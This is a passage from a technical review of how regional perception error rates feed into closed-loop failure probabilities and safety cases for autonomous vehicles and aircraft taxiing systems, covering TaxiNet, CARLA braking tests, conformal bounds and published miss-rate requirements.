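$$\sum_r w'_r\,(p'_r - p_r).$$

If fog becomes twice as common, the miss rate in each condition stays the same, and reweighting correctly gives an overall rate of 0.38%. If a scratched lens raises the daylight miss rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the overall rate rises to 0.46%, but reweighting still gives 0.28% because the weights haven't changed.

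Whether a change affects only the weights depends partly on how engineers drew the regions. For TaxiNet, if cloudless afternoons, with their shadow, have their own region, more afternoon taxiing changes only the weights, and reweighting corrects the overall rate. A scratched lens changes the images themselves, so reweighting wouldn't correct the rate even with finer regions.

Changes in the weights are much easier to detect than changes in the rates. An operator can track the weights from unlabelled logs, and the 2022 Liverpool paper suggests updating the profile during operation and adding an algorithm to detect sudden shifts. Detecting a change in the rates requires new, reliably labelled data, often a lot of it. In 1,000 new daylight encounters, the old miss rate would produce one miss on average and the tripled rate three, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 encounters,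 the averages would be ten and thirty, a difference much less likely to be chance.

### Testing an old model against new data

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate the probability that measured rates still hold in a new environment. Using data from the old environment, they calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each possible output in each true state, such as a range of positions. They use these intervals to analyse the safety of the whole system, so the safety result applies to the new environment only if the output probabilities there fall within the intervals.

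They then collect labelled data from the new environment. For each state, they start with one imaginary observation of every possible output and add the new counts. The totals define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each set of output probabilities is, given the new data. They draw many sets from this distribution. The share that falls inside all of the old intervals is the probability that the old model still holds in that state.

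The calculation is easiest to follow with only two outputs, right and wrong. Suppose the old interval for the error rate is 1% to 3%.

| New images | Errors | Probability that the rate is still between 1% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 87% |
| 500 | 30 | less than 0.1% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0 | 28% |

The second row is the alarm that engineers want. The third row is also an alarm, even though the detector has improved, because the new rate is probably below the old interval. For a safety claim about error rates, it would make more sense to check only the upper end of the interval. In the last row, 20 images are too few to tell. A low probability can therefore mean that conditions have become worse or better, or that there isn't enough data.

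Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They divided the area into 576 squares and collected 200 estimates in each. For every new environment, they recorded 1,000 runs and took the median probability over the states. In four unchanged environments, the median was between 65% and 78%, and the agent always succeeded. In ten others, they added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimates. The median was zero in all ten, and the agent's success rate ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%.

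The separation is perfect, but these were very large changes. Even the smallest added error was bigger than two units, which is how close the agent must get to the target to count as successful. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't say conclusively whether those environments were outside the old model. An operator would most need help with such cases, where a camera has become somewhat worse and nobody has noticed. Peper and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated car that uses camera images to climb a hill, but they report the check only for the original level of image noise.

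The median is also a weak summary because nearly half the states could have a probability of zero without affecting it. If night were one of ten driving regions, the miss rate at night could triple and the median might barely change. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a state with few new observations gets a very low probability, which would dominate a worst-case measure.

The safety analysis requires the old intervals to hold in every state at once, and the probability of that is much lower than the median. Suppose the new runs visit only 20 states and the median is 78%. At least ten of those states have a probability of 78% or less. Since the method treats the states separately, the probability that the intervals hold in all 20 is at most $0.78^{10}$, or about 8%, even in an environment that hasn't changed. Wider intervals would raise this probability but weaken what the safety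 analysis can prove. A list of the regions with their probabilities and numbers of new observations would be more useful to an operator than the median, because it would show which rates to measure again.

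## From regional error rates to the safety of the whole system

Weighting the regional rates gives the share of outputs that will be wrong, but not how often the system will crash. A closed-loop analysis accounts for the fact that the controller corrects some errors at the next image, while others put the system in a state where the next error is more dangerous.

### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

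Most of these analyses have four steps, which the TaxiNet model of Păsăreanu and colleagues shows in a simple form.

The engineers first divide the system's possible situations into a finite number of states. TaxiNet's model has five positions and three headings, which gives 15 states. The centre position extends 1.6 metres to either side of the line, the next two extend to 4.8 metres, and the outer two to 8 metres. A run ends in failure if the aircraft goes beyond 8 metres, where it has left the taxiway, or turns beyond 35 degrees, where it can no longer manoeuvre easily.

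Next, they divide each count in the confusion matrix by its row total to estimate the probability of each perception output in each state. For an aircraft on the centreline, TaxiNet outputs the correct position 84.2% of the time, places it too far right 14.8% of the time, and places it too far left 1% of the time.

The third step adds the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, both of which are short tables here. The first gives a command (straight on, left or right) for each pair of estimates, and the second gives the next state for each state and command. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. If TaxiNet estimates that it is pointing left, the controller turns right to correct an error that isn't there. Across all combinations of estimates, the probability is 61% that the controller goes straight on, 27% that it turns right and 12% that it turns left.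 After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right.

In symbols, let $\alpha(s,y)$ be the probability of output $y$ in state $s$, let $g(y)$ be the controller's command, and let $f(s,u)$ be the next state after command $u$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y:\, f(s,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s,y).$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state.

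Finally, the engineers choose a starting state, apply $P$ once for each move, and add up the probability that has reached a failure state. Păsăreanu and colleagues use PRISM, a program that does this for large chains. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps. The camera and the network enter the model only through $\alpha$, so the computing time doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has.

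### What the TaxiNet model predicts

The table below comes from multiplying out the published probabilities for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight. The run-time check rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to get wrong.

| | Leaves the taxiway | Turns past 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves, no check | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 moves, with check | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 29 moves, no check | 21% | 26% |
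| 29 moves, with check | 14% | 13% |

TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in about a third of the images in which the aircraft points straight, but only 2.6% of runs fail in the first three moves because the controller usually recovers. After the first few moves, about 2.3% of the surviving runs fail at each further move, so nearly half of all runs have failed after 29 moves.

About 99% of the departures from the taxiway are on the right. When the aircraft is pointing straight, TaxiNet reports "left" 30.4% of the time and "right" only 2.1%, so most of the needless turns are to the right. Once the aircraft is pointing right, TaxiNet often fails to detect this. These two errors would be much less harmful if they pushed the aircraft in opposite directions, but the accuracy score would be the same.

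#### The run-time check

To build the check, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images. They looked for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when its estimate was off by more than one metre or five degrees. One such pattern matched 755 images. In use, the system discards any image that matches a selected pattern and takes a new image.

The check passed 9,125 of the 11,108 test images. On those, position accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78% and heading accuracy from 69.99% to 76%. These gains are modest, but the check halves the heading failures over 29 moves and prevents a third of the departures from the taxiway. It removes some of the most harmful errors, such as reading "right" as "left", which TaxiNet does in 4.8% of the accepted images, down from 10.7%. Other estimates got worse, including position when the aircraft was moderately to the right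 of the line, where accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%. The closed-loop model is useful here because it weights the gains and losses by their effect on the aircraft.

The model probably overstates how effective the check is, because it assumes that retries are independent and take no time. In the model, the aircraft stays where it is while the camera takes up to ten images.

#### Intervals that cover three moves

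The failure probabilities in the table are calculated as if the estimated error rates were exact. Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool called FACT, which turns the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability. With a two-hour limit, they couldn't compute this interval for horizons longer than four steps, even after leaving out every transition that never occurred in the data.

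Four steps in the code allow three moves, the fewest that can take the aircraft from the centreline to the edge of the taxiway. The intervals for leaving the taxiway therefore cover only the quickest ways to fail. Nobody has calculated how uncertain the 21% is.

The probability that the system aborts within four steps is around one in a million, and FACT's intervals for it did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose, as they should. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software can't handle such small probabilities. This limitation matters more for a system fit for real use than for TaxiNet, because such a system would have small probabilities everywhere.

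### Intervals for a braking car

The reliability of a car's obstacle detector depends strongly on the distance to the obstacle. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) fits a distance-dependent confusion matrix to perception data. The model can then use a low detection probability when the car is far away and a higher one as it gets close. But it uses a single estimated probability for each distance bin and does not account for sampling error or changes within the bin.

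Cleaveland and colleagues use an interval Markov decision process, which replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval. The "decision" part covers choices that the model leaves open. For instance, a bin covers a range of distances, so the car's next bin may depend on its exact distance within the current one. The model checker then finds the lowest and highest crash probabilities across all combinations of these choices and of probabilities within the intervals.

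A small range in the detector's miss rate can produce a large range in the car's crash probability. Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle three times in a row, with a miss rate of 10% each time. If the misses are independent, the crash probability is 0.1%. If the miss rate can be anywhere from 5% to 15%, a threefold range, the crash probability can be anywhere from 0.0125% to 0.34%, a 27-fold range.

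#### Building the intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues divide distance into bins and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each. They use the union bound to set the confidence for each bin so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with the stated overall confidence.

These intervals cover the average detection probability in a bin, but the car may spend its time at the bad end. To allow for this, they fit a smooth S-shaped curve, a logistic regression, to the detection data from all distances. The amount by which the curve changes across bin $s$ is

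$$\delta_s = \max_{x\in s} LR(x) - \min_{x\in s} LR(x),$$

where $LR(x)$ is the fitted detection probability at distance $x$. They then lower the bottom of the interval by $\delta_s$ and raise the top by the same amount.

The width of the bins involves a trade-off. Narrow bins contain few observations, which makes the Clopper-Pearson intervals wide. Wide bins contain more data but also more variation, so they need more widening. The synthetic detector that Cleaveland and colleagues use as a test case gives a convenient example. It detects an obstacle $d$ metres away with probability

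$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1(d-35)}},$$

which is 95% at 5 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. Suppose engineers have 100 independent observations for every metre from 0 to 50 and want 95% confidence overall. For a bin centred on 35 metres, the margins on each side of the estimate are as follows, in percentage points.

| Bin width | Sampling margin | Widening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16.5 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
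| 2.5 m | 9.7 | 6.2 | 15.9 |
| 5 m | 6.4 | 12.4 | 18.8 |
| 10 m | 4.1 | 24.5 | 28.6 |

The best of these widths is 2.5 metres. With more data, the best width would be smaller, because the sampling margin shrinks as observations accumulate but the widening doesn't. Narrow bins also make the model larger and slower to check.

#### Testing the intervals against crashes

Cleaveland and colleagues ran their main test in the CARLA driving simulator. The detector was a version of YOLO11, a widely used object detection network. The controller brakes only when the detector reports the obstacle, and it chooses no, light or full braking according to the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. Coming within 5 metres of the obstacle counts as a collision.

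The detection data came from the constant-speed runs at 6 metres a second. In 500 runs of the complete braking system, each starting from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres a second, the car crashed 330 times, a crash rate of 66% (95% interval 62% to 70%).

The widened model's range of crash probabilities contained that whole interval at every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range was right only for small bins. The model with single estimated probabilities was wrong at every bin width. (It still gives a range, because the motion model leaves some choices open.)

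The single estimates came from 181,000 frames, so sampling noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their failure. Detection may have changed within the bins, it may have differed between a steady 6 metres a second and hard braking from 20, and misses may have persisted from one frame to the next. The widening is designed to cover only the changes within bins, so if it also covered the other two effects in this experiment, it did so by luck.

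The success of the widened ranges is weaker evidence than it appears. All the bin widths used the same detection data and the same 500 braking runs, so they amount to one test with different settings. A very wide range is also bound to contain the right answer, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe theirs as quite conservative for large bins. In the synthetic case, widening the ranges by only 70% of the calculated amount was still enough. The tested system crashed in two runs out of three, and for a system that crashes once in a million runs, a conservative range might be too wide to be useful.

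#### The assumption behind the widening

The proof that the range contains the true crash probability assumes that $\delta_s$ is at least as large as the real change in detection probability within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical study to future work.

A fitted logistic curve can only rise or fall steadily with distance, but a real detector can perform worse over a short range of distances. Suppose it finds an obstacle 95% of the time throughout a 5-metre bin, except for a half-metre stretch where glare cuts the probability to 50%. The average over the bin is 90.5%. If the sampling margin is two points and the fitted curve changes by three points across the bin, the widened interval runs from 85.5% to 95.5%, far above the 50% probability of detection in the glare.

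Some evidence suggests that the logistic shape is wrong for YOLO11. When Cleaveland and colleagues used the logistic regression's own confidence intervals in the model instead of the binned ones, the CARLA results missed the true crash probability for small bins. The widening relies on a weaker assumption, that the slope of the curve is about right. But the safety proof still depends on a curve that failed when used directly, which is uncomfortable. More data would not fix this, because the widening would settle at the slope of the best-fitting logistic curve even if the detector does not follow that curve.

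### When the light changes on the way

A single table of error rates for all conditions can mislead in a closed loop even if the rates are correct on average. Watson and colleagues therefore build one 20-step Markov chain for TaxiNet in bright light and another for the dark, then join them end to end to represent a trip on which the light changes. For comparison, they build a pooled chain, which in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step.

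The table gives the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright trip and little more than half the right value for a dark one.

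The order of the conditions also matters, especially if the aircraft starts out of position. When it probably starts within 4.8 metres of the line but could have any heading, the failure probability is 37.1% for bright then dark and 57.0% for dark then bright. This is likely because an aircraft starting in good light has time to straighten up before its perception deteriorates.

The pooled result also gives a rough check on the earlier TaxiNet model, which came from the same images. Compounded over 40 moves, the earlier model's failure probability is about 59%, nearly twice the pooled 30.7%. One known difference is that Watson and colleagues use a single confusion matrix for position and heading, while the earlier model treats the two errors as independent. There may be other differences, but the independence assumption could account for the gap, so it deserves prominent discussion.

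#### Any order of conditions

An operator usually can't say in advance when the light will change. Watson and colleagues handle this with a rule that works for any sequence. Suppose there is a set of starting conditions with two properties. From anywhere in the set, a 20-step block fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, in either lighting. And the runs that survive the block end up back in the set. Then $k$ blocks, in any order, fail with probability at most

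$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

One such set for TaxiNet has $\varepsilon = 0.306$. The bound is 30.6% for one block, 52% for two and 84% for five, which is too high to support a safety claim. The bound is also loose, because it applies the worst-case rate to every block, even the bright ones.

The bound holds only for starts inside the set. The dark trip in the table fails with probability 55.1%, above the two-block bound of 52%. So the set must exclude some of the starts that the table allows, even though those starts are in the ideal position at least 90% of the time.

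Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car that uses lidar, with separate chains for left turns, right turns and straights. Its worst-case failure probability was 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns, so a designer might allow the car on a clockwise circuit but not on an anticlockwise one. On straights, they obtained a failure probability of zero for a track of any length.

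That zero should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from observed shares without confidence intervals. With 1,000 simulated lidar readings for each state, the upper bound on the probability of an output that never appeared is about 0.3%. If one of those unseen outputs could steer the car into a wall, the risk of a crash would be substantial on a long enough track. Watson and colleagues advise treating their computed probabilities with skepticism because the models are high-level simplifications.

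### Bounding the size of the error instead of its rate

All these models assume that, once the state is known, each perception output is independent of the others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by treating a complete run as one observation. It estimates how large the perception error gets in each region during a run, instead of how often an error occurs.

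Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on a future one. If 1,500 past runs and a new run are interchangeable, the new run's largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,501, so it has about a 5% chance of being among the largest 5%. This holds for any error distribution.

Engineers record many runs with the controller that the system will use. For each run, they note only the largest error in each region. They then rank each region's values and choose one near the top as its bound. If three regions share a 5% allowance equally and all 1,500 runs pass through a region, that region's bound is the 25th largest value. By the union bound, the errors in a new run stay within all three regions' bounds with at least 95% probability.

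Errors within a run can be correlated to any degree, because each run contributes one number per region. A detector that detects nothing for two seconds, for example, has a large error in that run.

The last step is a reachability analysis, which uses the known equations of motion and controller to calculate every state the system could reach if its perception errors stayed within the bounds. If none of those states is unsafe, at least 95% of runs are safe. The other 5% may well be safe too, but the analysis doesn't cover them.

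#### Results and cost

Geng and colleagues compared their method, which sets a bound for each region, with an earlier one that sets a bound for each moment in time. They used a search algorithm to choose the regions from one set of runs, then computed the bounds from a separate set.

One test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than those from the best version of the time-based method. In 2,000 test runs, the perception error stayed within its bounds 95.2% of the time, against 94.2% for the time-based bounds. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, however, the reachable sets were much larger than those from the time-based method.

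The other test had a one-tenth-scale racing car take a corner using lidar. Separating regions gave a best total size of 2.456 square metres, almost the same as the time-based method's 2.469. The guaranteed distance from the walls increased by about a centimetre, to 21 centimetres. Separating regions seems to help mainly when the error depends on the state in a way that time doesn't already capture.

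The guarantee depends on new runs being like the recorded ones, including their starting positions and controller. The network in Mountain Car was trained on sharp images, but the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the bounds accounted for the blur. A new kind of blur or a new controller would invalidate the bounds, although the state-by-state rates in the Markov models can still be valid with a new controller.

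Raising the guarantee from 95% to 99.99% with nine regions would require cutting each region's allowance to about 1 in 90,000. The method would then give a region an infinite bound until about 90,000 recorded runs had passed through it.

### What the computed probability is conditional on

A closed-loop analysis produces a conditional statement: if the inputs to the model are right, the probability of failure is at most some number.

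The data must represent what the system will encounter in each state. In the CARLA study, every detection image showed the same red Toyota from a car moving at a constant speed. The calculated range therefore describes braking for that Toyota, and it assumes that distance alone determines how well the detector works. Engineers can check old rates against labelled data from a new environment. The closed loop makes this harder because a car that brakes late reaches states that a cautious test drive never does, and the rates matter most in those states.

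The motion model also has to be right. TaxiNet's model moves the aircraft in whole bins, so one needless right turn takes it from the centreline to somewhere between 1.6 and 4.8 metres to the right, at an angle of more than 11 degrees. The model includes neither the aircraft's speed nor the length of a step in seconds, so the 21% chance of leaving the taxiway within 29 moves can't be converted into a risk per kilometre. Cleaveland and colleagues are more careful and require their motion model to include every bin the car could reach, but it still represents braking with a simple formula and a fixed maximum deceleration. If the brakes are weaker on a wet road, the car can behave in ways the proof doesn't cover, even with no perception errors.

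The condition most likely to fail is that the state contains everything relevant to the next error. In TaxiNet's model, the quickest way off the taxiway takes three mistakes. The network reports a false heading, and the aircraft turns right. The network then twice fails to detect that the aircraft is pointing right, and the aircraft runs straight off the edge. The model gives these mistakes probabilities of 26.6%, 19.9% and 17.2%, which multiply to 0.9%. But the state includes only position and heading, not why the network made its second mistake. If the cause was a shadow that is still in view at the next image, the third mistake may be almost certain, which would raise the probability of the whole sequence to about 5.3%. The 0.9% estimate would then be too low by a factor of about six, even if every rate in the confusion matrix were exactly right.

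Engineers can add the missing information to the state, as Watson and colleagues do with the lighting. They could also add whether the previous output was wrong. Each addition divides the same test data among more states, which widens the interval for every rate. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by recording whole runs, but they need new recordings whenever the controller changes.

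## Using regional rates in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim is about harm, such as crashes per million miles, while a regional misperception rate is about a detector's outputs. *The missing link* criticises earlier safety-case templates for leaving out the steps that connect the two. One template includes sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but it doesn't explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

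The paper's template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. Engineers divide this limit among hazardous situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. For each situation, they bound how often it occurs and how often the detector makes the sequence of errors that would cause a crash. They then split the second bound by conditions such as heavy rain, until they reach error rates that a test can measure. Every step between the test results and the crash limit is a mathematical deduction, so an assessor only has to question the stated premises and the measurements.

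### One argument from target to test

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a car driving at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The car brakes as soon as it estimates that the nearest obstacle is less than $c$ metres away, and it needs $b$ metres to stop. It therefore avoids a collision if at least one distance estimate falls below $c$ while the obstacle is between $c$ and $b$ metres away.

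If the car makes $k$ estimates $D_1,\dots,D_k$ in that stretch, it hits the obstacle only if all of them are too high:

$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(D_1>c,\dots,D_k>c) \le \min_j P(D_j>c).$$

The second step uses the bound on joint errors, which holds however the errors in successive frames depend on each other.

The target is less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, the car meets fewer than 1,000 obstacles over that distance, so it may miss at most one in 1,000:

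$$p_{\text{required}} = \frac{\text{acceptable collisions per km}}{\text{obstacles per km}} = \frac{10^{-5}}{0.01} = 0.001.$$

Engineers derive most perception requirements in this way, by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by the rate of opportunities for harm.

Engineers also have to choose which estimates to test, because the bound uses the misperception rate at the distance where the detector does best, and they may not know which distance that is. Picking the lowest of several measured rates would make the detector look too good. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that the lowest rate can't be higher than the average, so engineers can use the average rate over frames sampled at random from the whole stretch. They must not use the detector's output to choose the frames.

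#### Adding regions

The original example has only one set of conditions. Suppose instead that 90% of obstacles appear in daylight, 9% at night and 1% in fog. The requirement then applies to the weighted average of the regional miss rates, $\sum_r w_r p_r \le 0.001$, and engineers can divide it among the regions in many ways. This is one of them:

| Region | Share of obstacles | Required miss rate | Share × rate | Error-free approaches needed |
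|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.05% | 0.045% | about 9,210 |
| Night | 9% | 0.3% | 0.027% | about 1,530 |
| Fog | 1% | 2% | 0.020% | about 230 |

The weighted rates add up to 0.092%, just under the limit of 0.1%. The last column is for 99% confidence in each region. With 99% confidence in the obstacle rate and in the shares too, we can be at least 95% confident that all five claims hold.

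This division allows one collision per 5,000 kilometres in fog, which is 20 times the target average rate. Statistics can't show whether that is acceptable. If the regulator wants a miss rate below 0.1% in every region, the fog test needs about 4,600 error-free approaches instead of 230.

Each link in the argument has a premise that the assessor can question.

| Claim | Evidence | Premise |
|---|---|---|
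| One collision per 100,000 km is acceptable | Accident statistics and a regulator's decision | The target counts the right kind of harm |
| Less than one obstacle per 100 km | Counts on sample roads | The car will use similar roads, and the count missed nothing |
| 90%, 9% and 1% of obstacles in the three regions | Logs of past use | Future use will have the same mix |
| One estimate below $c$ is enough to prevent a collision | Analysis of the brakes and controller | The brakes and the road surface are as good as assumed |
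| Miss rates below 0.05%, 0.3% and 2% | Tests in each region | The approaches are independent and representative, and the labels are right |

#### How far each premise can slip

An assessor can calculate how wrong each premise has to be before the argument fails. The margins here are small. The argument fails if the obstacle rate is 9% above the assumed limit, or if fog's share rises from 1% to 1.5% and daylight's share falls by the same amount. It is even more sensitive to label errors. If these could hide misses in 0.5% of daylight approaches, the daylight bound would rise to 0.55%, and the bound on collisions would be more than five times the target.

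The bound depends on the premise about the controller, which is easy to overlook. Many real cars act only after a tracker has confirmed an object over several frames. If the tracker needs three correct estimates in a row, one error may prevent braking, and the bound becomes the sum of three miss rates. The miss rate allowed for each estimate is then a third as large.

In the example, unnecessary braking is also assumed to be harmless because nobody is following the car. In traffic, it can cause a crash, so the safety case needs an argument about false alarms.

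A car that can't be proved safe may still be safe. To show that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the most favourable plausible case, in which errors in successive frames are independent. If a detector misses an obstacle in half of all frames and has six frames in which to detect it, it still misses 1.6% of obstacles entirely. With one obstacle per 100 kilometres, that is 16 collisions per 100,000 kilometres, so the car fails even under this favourable assumption. With a miss rate of 1% per frame, the car might have anything from one collision per 10,000 kilometres to practically none. Engineers then can't determine whether it is safe from either argument, and need data on how errors persist from frame to frame.

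### Why published requirements differ

Published requirements range from one error in 1,000 obstacles to one error in hundreds of thousands of hours. Much of the difference comes from what counts as an error and how many errors are harmless.

#### The highway study

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) starts from German accident statistics. In 2019, drivers covered 252.8 billion kilometres on German motorways and caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident in about 130,000 hours. The study sets a target of one in a million hours for an automated car.

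Failing to detect the vehicle ahead causes a collision only in a dangerous situation, such as when that vehicle is braking or the car is closing in on it quickly. Oboril and colleagues used drone recordings of motorway traffic to measure how often such situations occur. They split the data by speed because faster cars were in dangerous situations less often.

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving | Time in a dangerous situation |
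|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five leads to a collision. (The paper also gives this average as 0.176, apparently by mistake.) The car can therefore have at most five severe misses in a million hours, or one in 200,000. The paper rounds this to an error rate below 1 in 100,000.

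That figure is per hour, although the paper's introduction gives it without a unit. At five frames a second, one miss in 200,000 hours is one miss in 3.6 billion frames. Someone who read the requirement as one miss in 100,000 frames would accept a detector that misses 36,000 times as often as allowed.

Oboril and colleagues then tried the calculation on a lidar detector, using 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gives about 12 errors an hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting three misses instead would give a collision about every 2.3 hours. Both results are far short of a million hours, but they used a research detector with a single sensor, and the recordings didn't come from highways.

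The calculation also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. In the worst case, all misses happen in dangerous situations, and the requirement becomes five times as strict.

#### Overlooked hazards

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from City St George's, University of London, and Intel. The model uses the same drone recordings but counts hazards instead of hours. A hazard is a period when the car could hit the vehicle ahead within five seconds. In the recordings, a hazard occurs about every 18 seconds and lasts about four seconds.

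In the model, the car either recognises a hazard at once or overlooks it. If it overlooks the hazard, it may recognise it late, have an accident, or pass it without consequences. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving is almost 2%, or about one accident in 460,000 hours.

The car meets about 1.8 million hazards in 9,100 hours and overlooks about 180 of them. If the chance of an accident over that time is 2%, about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 causes an accident. This is far more masking than in the highway study, where one severe miss in five causes a collision.

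| | Error | Target or result | Error rate | Errors that cause an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaicenavicius and colleagues | An obstacle missed throughout the braking stretch | One collision per 100,000 km | 1 in 1,000 obstacles | All |
| Oboril and colleagues | A miss that could cause severe injury | One severe accident in a million hours | 1 in 200,000 hours | About 1 in 5 |
| Popov and colleagues | A hazard not recognised at once | About one accident in 460,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hazards, or one in about 50 hours | About 1 in 9,000 |

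The studies don't contradict each other. Oboril and colleagues count only severe misses as errors, which excludes most harmless misses from the start. Popov and colleagues count every overlooked hazard, most of which the car soon recognises, and allow for the harmless ones afterwards. The braking example has a much weaker target, which allows a collision every 1,000 hours at 100 km/h.

A safety case that combined the strict definition of an error with the generous masking factor would count the same harmless situations twice and understate the accident rate by a factor of about 1,800.

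The masking factor in the hazard model is also an assumption. Popov and colleagues chose a range of probabilities that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, because they had no data to estimate them from. They found that the time for which a hazard stays overlooked makes almost no difference, but this is because their model doesn't make an accident more likely when the delay is longer. On a real road, a car that detects a stationary lorry after two seconds is more likely to hit it than one that detects it after half a second.

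#### Errors that don't change the decision

Driving software can also mask perception errors. In Fränzle and Hein's swerving example, if the car perceives the obstacle as slightly too near, it starts its manoeuvre earlier. Perceiving it as slightly too far away does no harm if the manoeuvre includes a safety margin. Their method rewrites the condition for a manoeuvre into a form that is equivalent in the real world but less sensitive to perception errors. It searches for the version that allows as many safe manoeuvres as possible while keeping wrongly approved ones below a set limit.

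A requirement derived for one version of the decision software may therefore be too strict or too lax for the next, even if the detector stays the same.

### Component tests or road miles

The main argument for component evidence is that it needs far less data. Vaicenavicius and colleagues consider a target of one collision per million kilometres. They divide it into limits of one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres and one miss per 1,000 obstacles. If both true rates are half their limits, about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 kilometres of obstacle counts give each test an 80% chance of passing, with 90% confidence overall. Showing this by driving would take 2.3 million collision-free kilometres. Much of the component evidence can also be reused. If engineers replace the detector, the obstacle counts are still valid, but the whole-car road test has to start again.

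The saving depends on the links. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that the perception data could come from laboratory experiments and the obstacle counts from public records. But suppose 1% of the obstacles on real roads are dark tarpaulins, which the detector always misses, and the laboratory experiments include none. The true miss rate is then at least ten times the limit, yet both tests can still pass.

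Road miles test the links together, including some that nobody thought of. If the car in the hazard model recognises every hazard immediately but responds wrongly to one in a million, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours is above 80%. A fleet on the road would soon encounter this problem, which perception tests can't reveal.

Road miles are difficult to use as evidence because so many are needed. US drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as those drivers.

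#### Starting from prior evidence

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines road miles with evidence from design and component testing. The assessor supplies only a partial prior, the probability $\theta$ that the car's fatality rate is already below an ambitious engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Many complete prior distributions fit this partial prior, and the paper uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

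With no fatalities, that worst case puts probability $\theta$ at the goal itself and the rest just above the rate $p$ that the manufacturer wants to rule out. Applying Bayes' rule and solving for the miles needed for 95% confidence gives approximately

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(19\,\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the goal is for a car to be 100 times as safe as human drivers, but the claim is only that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles, because that is the confidence the test was supposed to provide.

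The prior therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as the miles driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems have proved fault-free. Regional perception tests could contribute, but they can hardly justify 90% confidence alone. The goal is about one fatality in nine billion miles, and a test with a few thousand approaches can support a claim of meeting it only through links like those in the braking example.

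A single fatality also greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. With a 90% prior, supporting the claim that the rate is below 4.12 fatalities per billion miles takes about 186 million miles if there are no fatalities and 3.88 billion if there is one. With one fatality, an assessor who started out treating all rates as equally likely would need less than a third as many miles.

#### Miles in different conditions

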